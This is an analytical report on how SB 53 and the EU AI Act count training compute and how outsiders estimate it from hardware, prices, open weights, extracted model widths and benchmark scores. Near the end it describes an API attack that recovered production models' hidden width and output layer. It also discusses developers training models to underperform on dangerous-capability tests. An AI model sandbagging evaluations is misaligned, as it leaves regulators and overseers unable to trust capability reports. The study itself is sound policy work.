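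*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, suggests that California may have to count the teacher's compute towards the student's total. Otherwise a developer could train a large teacher and distil it into a small model that has frontier capabilities but is not covered by SB 53. If one company trains both models, it avoids only the transparency report for the student, because training the teacher already makes it a frontier developer, even if it never releases the teacher. A company that distils someone else's model could avoid the law entirely.

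The European guidelines don't make clear whether a distilled model's total includes the compute used to train its parent. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), from the law firm DLA Piper, takes this to mean that the original model's compute counts for distilled versions too. But the annex excludes the compute used to train the parent, even where the parent and the new model are the same model. The two passages are consistent if a distilled version can inherit its parent's status without inheriting its compute total, but the guidelines don't state this explicitly.

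### Abandoned runs and shared base models

The rules largely agree that abandoned work does not count towards the total. The European Commission excludes experiments that improve a model only through what people learned from them, and the Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions and branches. Erben and colleagues compare failed experiments to earlier published research, which also helps a developer but is not counted.

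Deciding which runs count as abandoned is harder. A developer might run reinforcement learning ten times from the same starting point, using 3 × 10^24 operations each time, and release the best result. Under the Forum's rule, only the released run counts, for a total of 3 × 10^24. The Commission's reasoning about the 100 samples suggests counting all ten, or 3 × 10^25, because the developer needed the other nine to find the best. But the Commission applies that reasoning to data and does not say whether it extends to whole runs.

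Developers also build several products on one base model. Suppose two products share a base trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and each adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Each product's total is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, although the developer has used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP altogether. SB 53's threshold applies to a single model, so both products would probably fall below it. The Commission's guidelines treat them as the same model, so the compute for both branches may have to be added together. This makes little difference in Europe, where the base alone is six times the threshold.

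The European Commission's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), would have treated a provider's own modification as a distinct model if it used more than a third of the threshold, about 3 × 10^24 operations for systemic-risk models. The final text dropped this rule. The Forum proposes that developers report only the best variant of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months. That would save work, but outsiders would have no figures for the other variants.

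The rule for counting combined models can change the total by a factor of ten. If a developer builds one model out of ten that each took 10^25 operations to train, the Commission would add them up to 10^26. The Forum, the industry's association, would do the same if the developer then trains the combined model further as a whole. Erben and colleagues, who are independent experts, would count only the largest of the ten, for a total of 10^25, because they expect a combined model to draw mainly on abilities its parts already have. They concede that a developer could use their rule to hide compute.

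### Fine-tuning another company's model

Many companies adapt open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to their own purposes. Curl uses the example of Airbnb, which relies heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it would have to know whether the compute Alibaba used to train Qwen counts towards Airbnb's total.

Curl thinks SB 53 seems to require cumulative counting, because its definition of a frontier model covers both the original training run and later fine-tuning. If Airbnb used 10^22 operations to fine-tune a base model that took 1.2 × 10^26 to train, its model would be over the 10^26 threshold, and Airbnb, a travel company, might become a frontier developer. With separate counting, Airbnb's total would be 10^22, a ten-thousandth of the threshold. But then companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI, which sell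 AI products for programming, legal work and conversation, could build on open-weight models and offer capabilities at or near the frontier without SB 53 applying to them.

The definition of a frontier developer supports separate counting more than Curl's article suggests. It requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Airbnb would have used only 10^22 operations, even if far more had gone into the finished model. On this reading, a fine-tuned Qwen could be a frontier model while the company that fine-tuned it was not a frontier developer. The statute isn't explicit about this, and a court could prefer Curl's reading.

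As a compromise, Curl proposes counting all the compute in the model but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial business in developing AI. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. It would avoid the strangest results, but it would replace part of a numerical test with a judgement about what business a company is in, which smaller AI companies could dispute.

Cumulative counting also makes a company's regulatory status depend on a compute figure it may not have. Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen, so a company that adapts the model may not know whether the combined total passes 10^26, and a regulator may not know either.

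As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It does not add the two companies' totals together. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. Airbnb's 10^22 would be far below that, while a programming company that added 2.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would be above it. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too, and the new provider must notify the Commission. The new provider has to document only its own changes.

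The Commission set the line relative to the original model's compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It expects a change of this size to alter the model's risks in ways the original provider could not have foreseen. But smaller changes can also matter greatly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o1 used less than 10% as much compute for reasoning training as its probable base model, GPT-4o, used for pretraining. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 48%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer, and the compute figures are guesses. Still, an outside company that achieved the same improvement on someone else's model would probably stay well below the one-third line.

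The one-third rule also needs the original model's training compute total. If the modifier cannot be expected to know that total and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model. Otherwise it is about 3.3 × 10^22, based on the 10^23 operations at which the Commission generally begins to treat a model as general-purpose. If a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations but kept the total secret, and the modifier could not estimate it, the modifier's limit would fall from 2 × 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24.

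## Estimating training compute from public information

When a developer keeps a model's training compute secret, companies adapting the model, journalists covering its release and regulators deciding whom to investigate have to estimate it. They can use the architecture-based or the hardware-based method, but they have to guess some of the inputs.

### Where the two formulas come from

In the architecture-based formula, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, the six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. To predict a token, the chips multiply each active parameter by some value and add the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Learning from the prediction takes about four more operations per parameter, two to find how the error depends on that parameter and two to pass the error back to the previous layer. The formula leaves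 out some smaller amounts of computation, such as comparing each token with the ones before it, which takes more operations as the text gets longer.

The hardware-based formula, chips × time × peak speed × utilisation, requires no information about the model. Outsiders usually know the peak speed, because manufacturers publish it. Nvidia's H100, for many years the standard chip for training, has a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is harder to estimate. Large training runs commonly achieve 30% to 50% of the peak, depending on how well the developer's engineers keep thousands of chips supplied with work.

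### DeepSeek-V3, worked both ways

DeepSeek published the inputs to both formulas in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model it released in December 2024. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek also reported that pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for export to China with the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. That is about 9.6 × 10^9 seconds, in which the chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10^24 operations at their peak speed of 989 trillion a second. The two methods give the same total if utilisation was about 35%.

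The 35% utilisation figure comes from dividing one total by the other, not from DeepSeek, so the two methods agree automatically. The comparison is therefore useful only as a check on whether 35% is believable. It is, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilisation would be about 17%.

This check can expose some false figures. If DeepSeek had claimed 266,400 chip-hours, a tenth of the published figure, the implied utilisation would have been about 350%, which is impossible. Claiming half the published hours would have implied 69%, which would look suspicious but might be accepted. If DeepSeek had halved both the tokens and the hours, the implied utilisation would still have been 35%, and this check would not have exposed the lie. The published figures are consistent with each other, which makes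 a careless or one-sided error unlikely but doesn't rule out tokens and hours that are wrong by the same proportion.

It also can't show whether DeepSeek left anything out. The 2.664 million hours cover only pretraining. The technical report lists another 119,000 hours for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, which together add less than 5%. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and trial runs, as most counting rules would. Synthetic data is harder to account for, because DeepSeek used one of its own reasoning models to write some of V3's post-training examples and the report gives no separate figure for the compute this took. The European Commission's rules would generally count that compute.

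None of this is likely to change V3's legal position. Its 3.3 × 10^24 operations are a third of the European threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of the Californian one. V3 would reach the European threshold only if the omitted compute were at least twice what DeepSeek reported for pretraining.

An outsider working from the same public information could overestimate V3's training compute by using the wrong parameter count. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Putting the total into the formula gives 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and six times the European threshold.

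### Estimating a model whose developer publishes nothing

Few leading developers publish as much as DeepSeek. For most models that matter to a regulator, outsiders know neither the parameter count nor the chip-hours used in training. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for the research group's public database of AI models, says that papers and other sources often don't report compute directly and that estimating it can be hard. For closed models, Epoch's researchers use several kinds of indirect evidence.

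Hardware reports are the most direct source. Companies publicise their data centres, and journalists and analysts report on chip deliveries. Suppose a developer announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s and released a large model some months later. An outsider might assume that the training run used between half and all of the chips, lasted 60 to 120 days, and achieved 30% to 50% of the chips' peak performance. The low ends of these ranges give 7.7 × 10^25 operations and the high ends give 5.1 × 10^26, so the estimate falls on both sides of California's threshold even though the outsider knows the cluster's exact size. If the developer trained in 8 bits, the upper figure could double.

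A model's price gives a clue to its size. Processing an input token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a bigger model costs more to run. Suppose a company charges $5 per million input tokens and has a 75% gross margin, leaving $1.25 for computing. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation, $1.25 buys about 8.9 × 10^17 operations, or 8.9 × 10^11 per token. That suggests a model with about 445 billion active parameters. With a 50% margin, the same price would suggest 890 billion.

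The speed of a model's replies gives a second clue to its size. Before producing each new token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, and manufacturers publish how fast their chips can do this. Eight H100s can together read about 27 trillion bytes a second. If a model uses 450 billion parameters stored in one byte each, the chips can read them all about 60 times a second, so a service that produces 60 tokens a second could be running a model of roughly that size. But developers have ways to produce several tokens from one reading, and they can spread a model over more chips. An outsider who doesn't know that a developer has done either will underestimate the model's size.

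Neither clue says how long the developer trained the model, so the estimator still has to guess the number of tokens. A common approach is to assume that the developer chose the ratio of tokens to parameters that gives the best model for the money. If that ratio is r, the formula becomes

training compute ≈ 6 × r × (active parameters)²

Because the parameter count is now squared, any error in it is squared too. If the company in the pricing example had a margin of 50% and the outsider assumed 75%, the outsider would estimate half the true parameter count and a quarter of the true compute.

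When other evidence is thin, estimators can use benchmark scores. They plot compute against scores for models with known training compute, then read off how much compute would normally produce the closed model's score. This works only while the relationship between compute and scores stays the same. If a developer finds better algorithms and reaches a given score with a third of the usual compute, the estimate will be three times too high. Reinforcement learning also leads to overestimates. On a capability index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Epoch estimates that the reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably added less than 10% to the compute, so an estimate based on o1's score alone would have been much too high.

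### Stated uncertainty and missing models

Epoch AI attaches a confidence rating to its records. According to its *Changelog*, it has defined these ratings since June 2024 in terms of 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Such an interval is more useful to a regulator than a single figure. An estimate of 2 × 10^26 would be strong evidence that a model is over California's threshold if the interval ran from 1.5 × 10^26 to 2.7 × 10^26, but weak evidence if it ran from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^27.

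Many models have no compute estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable base models from 2023, of which 26 (37%) had no compute value in the database. Epoch's list also includes only publicly known models, so it misses any that a developer trained for its own use and never announced.

Developers have not become more forthcoming since then. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers found that training compute was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added criteria and assessed some companies for the first time.

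The gaps also affect forecasts of how many models the laws will cover. In May 2025, Epoch's median forecast was about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, assuming that the compute of the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Its conservative scenario had 10 models and its aggressive one 80. The first model in Epoch's database estimated to exceed that threshold was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. Both forecasts start from past compute figures for individual models, many of which are outside estimates.

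Epoch also counts models differently from SB 53. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, whereas SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model. Even a perfectly accurate forecast from Epoch therefore wouldn't give the number of reports California should expect.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Outsiders rarely learn how accurate their estimates of training compute were, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave them a partial answer for its Claude models.

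In a debate about how laboratories could agree to slow down, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them considerably fewer, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, made the same points on X that day.

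Kaplan's explanation was that better algorithms have recently contributed more to the growth of capabilities than bigger training runs, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. If that is right, it would also explain why the estimates were too high. An estimator who calibrates on older models will overestimate the compute used to train a strong new model, because part of the improvement came from algorithms.

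Some published estimates for Anthropic's models had been well above 10^26 operations. For example, *my picture of the present in ai*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, described Mythos, the first of Anthropic's largest class of models, as plausibly among the first models big enough to make good use of 10^27 operations. The post used the squared formula above. With 120 training tokens per active parameter, a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters would need 6 × 120 × (1.2 × 10^12)² ≈ 10^27 operations.

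This estimate could still be right, because Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models and Mythos, as one of the largest, is an obvious possible exception. But the statement casts doubt on estimates for the company's mid-sized models, and at least one estimator changed his figures within hours.

### How one estimator revised his figures

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes and training runs on LessWrong, had estimated that the initial pretraining of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he concluded that some Opus models, most likely versions 4.5 to 4.8, were probably below 10^26, and identified which of his assumptions might have been wrong.

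| Assumption about the Opus 4 models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Utilisation when serving users | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Size of training cluster, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Pretraining compute implied by the first two rows | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

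The last row follows from the formula. Before the revision, 650 billion parameters at 120 tokens each meant 78 trillion tokens, and 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 operations. After the revision, 450 billion parameters at 60 tokens each meant 27 trillion tokens and 7.3 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter as many. The hardware method gives the same reduction. Half as many chips, each working at half the speed because 16-bit arithmetic is slower, perform a quarter of the operations in the same time.

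The new estimate assumes lower utilisation to keep the model's price plausible. The cost of processing a token rises with the number of active parameters and falls with utilisation. Active parameters divided by utilisation come to 1,000 billion under the old assumptions (650 billion / 0.65) and 1,125 billion under the new ones (450 billion / 0.4). The running costs are therefore nearly the same, and both versions fit what Anthropic charges and what outsiders believe about its margins. Nesov could not have used prices to determine which version was right.

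Many other combinations would fit. For example, a model with 650 billion active parameters and 29 tokens per parameter would need about the same 7.3 × 10^25 operations. Nesov presents the new figures as guesses and chose them because they agree with Anthropic's statement, so their agreement is no evidence that the statement is true.

One sentence from a developer also changed his forecast for the next generation. He now expects a large model, whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed until January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 16 bits, rather than the 6 × 10^27 in 8 bits he had expected before. Both figures are far above California's threshold, so the fourfold revision doesn't affect coverage, whereas the revision for the Opus models moved the estimate across the threshold.

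### Why outsiders cannot check the correction

Anthropic did not give a total for any model, say which models were above or below 10^26, or publish a counting method or margin of error. The correction gives outsiders a better idea of the typical size of a Claude training run, but they still have to rely on Anthropic's statement.

The missing counting method matters because many of the models may be close to the threshold. backslashN relays a clarification by McCandlish that the figures include post-training and reinforcement learning. This leaves open whether Anthropic also counted the compute for synthetic data or reward models, either of which could put a model over the threshold.

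How Anthropic builds one model from another could matter even more. Nesov suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes continue pretraining existing models, and that Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from a larger Mythos model. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on a model and later another 5 × 10^25 on continuing its pretraining under a new name. Neither run passes 10^26, but SB 53 counts the original run together with the developer's later modifications, and the sum is 1.2 × 10^26. Distillation could instead keep a model below 10^26, because the larger model's training may not count towards the smaller one's total.

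Anthropic's accounts don't resolve the matter either. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation in 16 bits, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. That quarter's spending could have paid for about 70 such runs. But developers also spend heavily on serving users and on experiments, and the total doesn't show how much went into one model.

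There are reasons to believe the statement. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing it had a competitive downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He argued that the matter had become too important to keep secret. Anthropic also favours a lower threshold, which by its own account would probably affect it more than most other developers. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to volunteer evidence that the current threshold is too high.

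However, the statement also benefits Anthropic, because it makes the company's training look efficient and because a model below 10^26 needs no transparency report under SB 53. McCandlish said he believed Anthropic trained more efficiently than its rivals, but that he could not see their figures. His comparison is therefore also an outside estimate, since an insider at one leading laboratory knows little more than the public about another's compute.

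If at least one of Anthropic's models passed 10^26 operations, the uncertainty affects only which models need their own reports. For a company that trained just one large model, it would also affect whether SB 53 applied.

### What a line at 10^26 misses

According to IT之家, McCandlish also warned that a rule based only on 10^26 operations may miss highly capable models, and said that relying on that threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He wanted regulators to look beyond the size of single training runs to what models can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

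According to 机器之心, Kaplan thought a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even without limiting the pace of its research. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. If he is right, the developers with the most compute could remain the most important ones even though the law no longer covers their individual models.

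backslashN called the news bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because dangerous models might soon be trainable on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Nesov was less pessimistic. He guessed that Fable 5, Anthropic's first generally available model of the Mythos class, took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods might cut the requirement to a third. Training an equally capable model would then take about 10^26 operations, which would still need a large cluster of about 32,500 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation. But this figure rests on several guesses, and if methods improved threefold again, about 11,000 chips would be enough.

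### How sure an estimate can make an outsider

A regulator needs to judge from an outside estimate how likely a model is to be over the compute threshold. Because the formulas multiply several uncertain quantities, errors are best expressed as factors, such as two or three times too high or too low. On a logarithmic scale, where each multiplication by ten is an equal step, these errors often roughly follow a bell curve.

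Suppose that estimates of closed models are typically off by a factor of three, in the sense that this is one standard deviation of the curve. About two-thirds of true values would then lie between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. The distance between an estimate and the threshold, counted in standard deviations, is

z = log(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ log 3

An estimate of 2 × 10^26 is twice California's threshold of 10^26, so z = log 2 ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.63. On the bell curve, that gives a 74% chance that the true total is above the threshold. For an estimate of 10^27, z is about 2.1 and the chance is 98%.

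These chances assume that estimates are too high as often as too low, which Kaplan disputes. If estimates are typically twice the true value, the outsider should halve each one before calculating the chances.

| Outside estimate | Chance of being above 10^26 if errors go both ways equally | Chance if estimates typically run twice too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 26% | 10% |
| 10^26 | 50% | 26% |
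| 2 × 10^26 | 74% | 50% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 93% | 80% |
| 10^27 | 98% | 93% |

Averaging several estimates would not remove such a bias. If ten researchers all assume that a developer's algorithms are only as efficient as last year's, their average will contain the same error. Outsiders also don't know how much to correct for it. Kaplan didn't say how large the overestimates typically are, and what holds for Anthropic may not hold for a less efficient developer.

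The 74% applies only if the outsider had no reason, before making the estimate, to expect one total more than another. Suppose instead that comparable models usually take around 3 × 10^25 operations, again give or take a factor of three. A careful estimator would then settle on about 7.7 × 10^25, between that figure and the new estimate, and the chance of being above the threshold would drop to 37%.

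Nesov's earlier figure for the Opus 4 models, 3 × 10^26, is one standard deviation above the threshold, which gives an 84% chance that the true total is over it. If the true total was below 10^26, the estimate was too high by more than a factor of three, which should happen about one time in six. One such miss doesn't discredit the method. Kaplan's claim that public estimates are typically too high is more damaging, because it applies to all of them.

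Even if estimates are unbiased, an outsider would need one of at least 6.1 × 10^26 to be 95% sure that a model is above 10^26, and one of at most 1.6 × 10^25 to be 95% sure that it is below. Both the old and the new figures for the Opus 4 models lie between these limits. The European threshold of 10^25 is easier to apply to these models because it is ten times lower. An estimate of 2 × 10^26 means a more than 99% chance that the model is above that threshold, and even Nesov's revised figure of 7.3 × 10^25 means a chance of about 96%.

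## Testing the model itself: size, benchmark scores and pretraining loss

Many leading models have estimated training compute too close to 10^26 operations for an outsider to classify them with confidence. An outsider can also test the model itself, by downloading its weights if the developer has published them, or by paying to use it. Testing gives good evidence of what the model can do and some evidence of its size, but very little evidence of its training compute.

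### What open weights reveal

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters exactly and use the accompanying files to work out how many are active for each token. Outsiders can therefore check that DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek also says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, but outsiders can't check this from the weights, which contain no record of how much text DeepSeek used.

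For a small model, the parameter count may be enough to show that pretraining is unlikely to have passed a compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so pretraining would need 10^26 ÷ (6 × 3.7 × 10^10) ≈ 450 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold, about 30 times what DeepSeek reported. That makes it very unlikely that pretraining alone passed the threshold. V3's size doesn't rule out passing the European threshold, which would take only 45 trillion tokens, since Alibaba has reported using about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models. A model with 400 billion active parameters would need only 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, so an outsider would also have to know the token count.

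In principle, an outsider could work backwards from how well the model predicts text. DeepMind researchers fitted a formula for this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and loss measures how badly the model predicts text. For 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.82. At that point more text hardly lowers the loss, so a small error in the measured loss causes a large error in the estimated number of tokens. An outsider would infer about 7 trillion tokens if the measurement was 1% too high, and about 36 trillion if it was 1% too low. The constants come from DeepMind's own training data, and a developer with better data would reach the same loss with fewer tokens.

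### Finding a closed model's width from its outputs

Even the size of a closed model is secret, but in 2024 two research groups found a way to recover one part of it from the model's outputs.

A language model represents the text it has read so far as a list of d numbers, which we can call h. The number d is the model's width. In its last step, the model multiplies h by a large table W, which has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary:

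scores = W × h

The result is a score for every possible next token. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 produces 100,000 scores that all depend on the same 4,096 numbers.

This leaves a pattern that an outsider can detect. In a tiny model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens, every list of five scores is some amount of W's first column plus some amount of its second. Any two different lists are therefore normally enough to build every other list by adding multiples of those two. For a real model, the outsider sends thousands of prompts and counts how many of the resulting lists are independent of one another, which is called the rank. The rank stops rising at the model's width, however many prompts the outsider adds.

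OpenAI's service gave probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), raised the scores of different tokens in turn until they had reconstructed full lists of scores. They found widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage, and recovered each model's final table, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but withheld the number. Finlayson and colleagues, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), estimated it at about 4,096.

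OpenAI and Google responded by changing their services to make the method harder to use, so outsiders can now use it only on services that still provide enough detail.

Even when the method works, it doesn't give the parameter count, because the outputs don't reveal the number of layers. A conventional model has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, so a model with a width of 4,096 has about 6.4 billion if it has 32 layers and 12.9 billion if it has 64. The formula can also greatly underestimate the total for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, it gives 37.6 billion. This happens to be close to the number of active parameters, but the model has 671 billion in total.

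### Estimating size from what a model remembers

Larger models can remember more obscure facts, which suggests another way to estimate their size. A tester could ask open-weight models thousands of questions about, say, the birthplaces of minor footballers, and plot their scores against their parameter counts. The tester could then estimate a closed model's size from its score on the same questions.

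The amount of knowledge a model stores grows fairly regularly with its size, but it also depends on training. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), trained models on invented biographies and found that they stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times. An outsider doesn't know how often a developer's data repeated a fact, and that alone could make an estimate of the model's size wrong by a factor of two. The test would fail completely if a chatbot searched the web without disclosing it, because its answers would no longer depend only on what the model had stored.

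A bigger problem for compute estimates is that memory depends mostly on total parameters, whereas training compute depends on active ones. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 5.5% of its parameters for each token, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B about 9%, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B all of them. A closed model with 600 billion total parameters could therefore have between 33 billion and 600 billion active ones. Even if an outsider knew the token count, the model's training compute would be uncertain by the same factor of 18. Price and speed are better guides to active parameters, so it would help to combine them with a memory test.

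### Benchmark scores as a coverage test

Lawmakers could avoid these problems by basing coverage on what a model can do. For example, they could cover any model that scores above 80% on a particular benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring them. Outsiders could then check coverage without seeing the company's records. The EU AI Act already lets the Commission consider benchmarks when it designates a model.

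The result would still have a margin of error. GPQA Diamond, the science test on which OpenAI's o1 scored 77%, has 198 questions. A model with a 77% chance of correctly answering each question of that difficulty would score between about 71% and 83% on 95% of tests of the same length. If the legal threshold were 80%, the choice of questions could decide whether the law applied.

Benchmarks also go out of date. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. A threshold of 85% would have identified the best models in 2023 but could not have separated the leaders from the rest in 2025.

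### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. They predict a model's score on a benchmark as

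score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and o3's at 2.51. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 33% for GPT-4o and 82% for o3. If the difficulty were 0, both would score above 99%, too close to show which model is more capable.

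C, D and α are unknown, so software searches for the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. This is enough because different models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. If one model was tested on benchmarks 1 to 4 and another on 4 to 7, their results on benchmark 4, together with other models' results, connect the two sets.

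The scores have no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty score would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch's public index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It scores the other models relative to these two and reports a confidence interval for each.

If a law had covered every model that scored above 150, only Google's Gemini 3 Pro would clearly have been covered, based on scores Epoch AI published for models released up to December 2025. It scored 154.0, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. Seven other models had intervals that included 150, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scored 145.3 with an interval of 139.5 to 152.5. A regulator could have covered all seven or none of them, depending on how it treated the uncertainty.

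Gemini 3 Pro's interval is about seven points wide. Epoch has estimated that the best models gain 16.6 points a year, so that is about five months of progress. The intervals are wider for older models, such as GPT-4, whose interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7.

The index's software fits all the scores together, so new results can shift the scores of old models, and a company could become covered without changing anything. Before a law could rely on the index, lawmakers would have to set which benchmarks and which version of the calculation to use, then update both as models improved.

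The index also reduces all of a model's abilities to one number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved interpreting images, while Gemini models showed the reverse. A model trained mainly for computer hacking could have a modest overall score even if it was strong in the ability that worries lawmakers.

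### What a low score can hide

Results depend on how hard the tester tries. A model may fail a task when asked once but succeed with better instructions, more time to reason, or software that lets it run programs and correct its mistakes. For this reason, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for low and high effort on the same three benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that many of the scores they collected from outside sources came from different test set-ups.

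An outsider can therefore use a capability test to show that a model is covered, but rarely to show that it isn't. A tester who gets a model to break into a computer system has shown that the model can do it, but if the tester fails, a better-funded team might still succeed. Safety policies rely partly on benchmarks to show what models cannot do, and fewer and fewer benchmarks are hard enough for this, according to a LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has warned that capability evaluations are "not on track" for the role that policymakers expect them to play.

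Developers could also lower a score on purpose, for example by training a model to do badly on the benchmark's questions or to refuse them. Kaplan doubts that this would be easy with a broad index. According to 机器之心, he argues that a developer would have to either make the product worse and lose customers, or lie about the results, which auditors could more easily detect. This is convincing for coding or mathematics, which customers pay for, but much less so for a test of whether a model can help design a virus. Few customers would notice if the model did badly at that, and many developers already train their models to refuse.

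A paying customer also can't test a model that the developer hasn't released. Charts Kaplan published in December 2026 include three unreleased Anthropic models. The latest scored 186.3 in November on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released. OpenAI also has an unreleased model. SB 53 covers models that developers use only internally, and the unreleased models appear to be the most capable ones at both companies.

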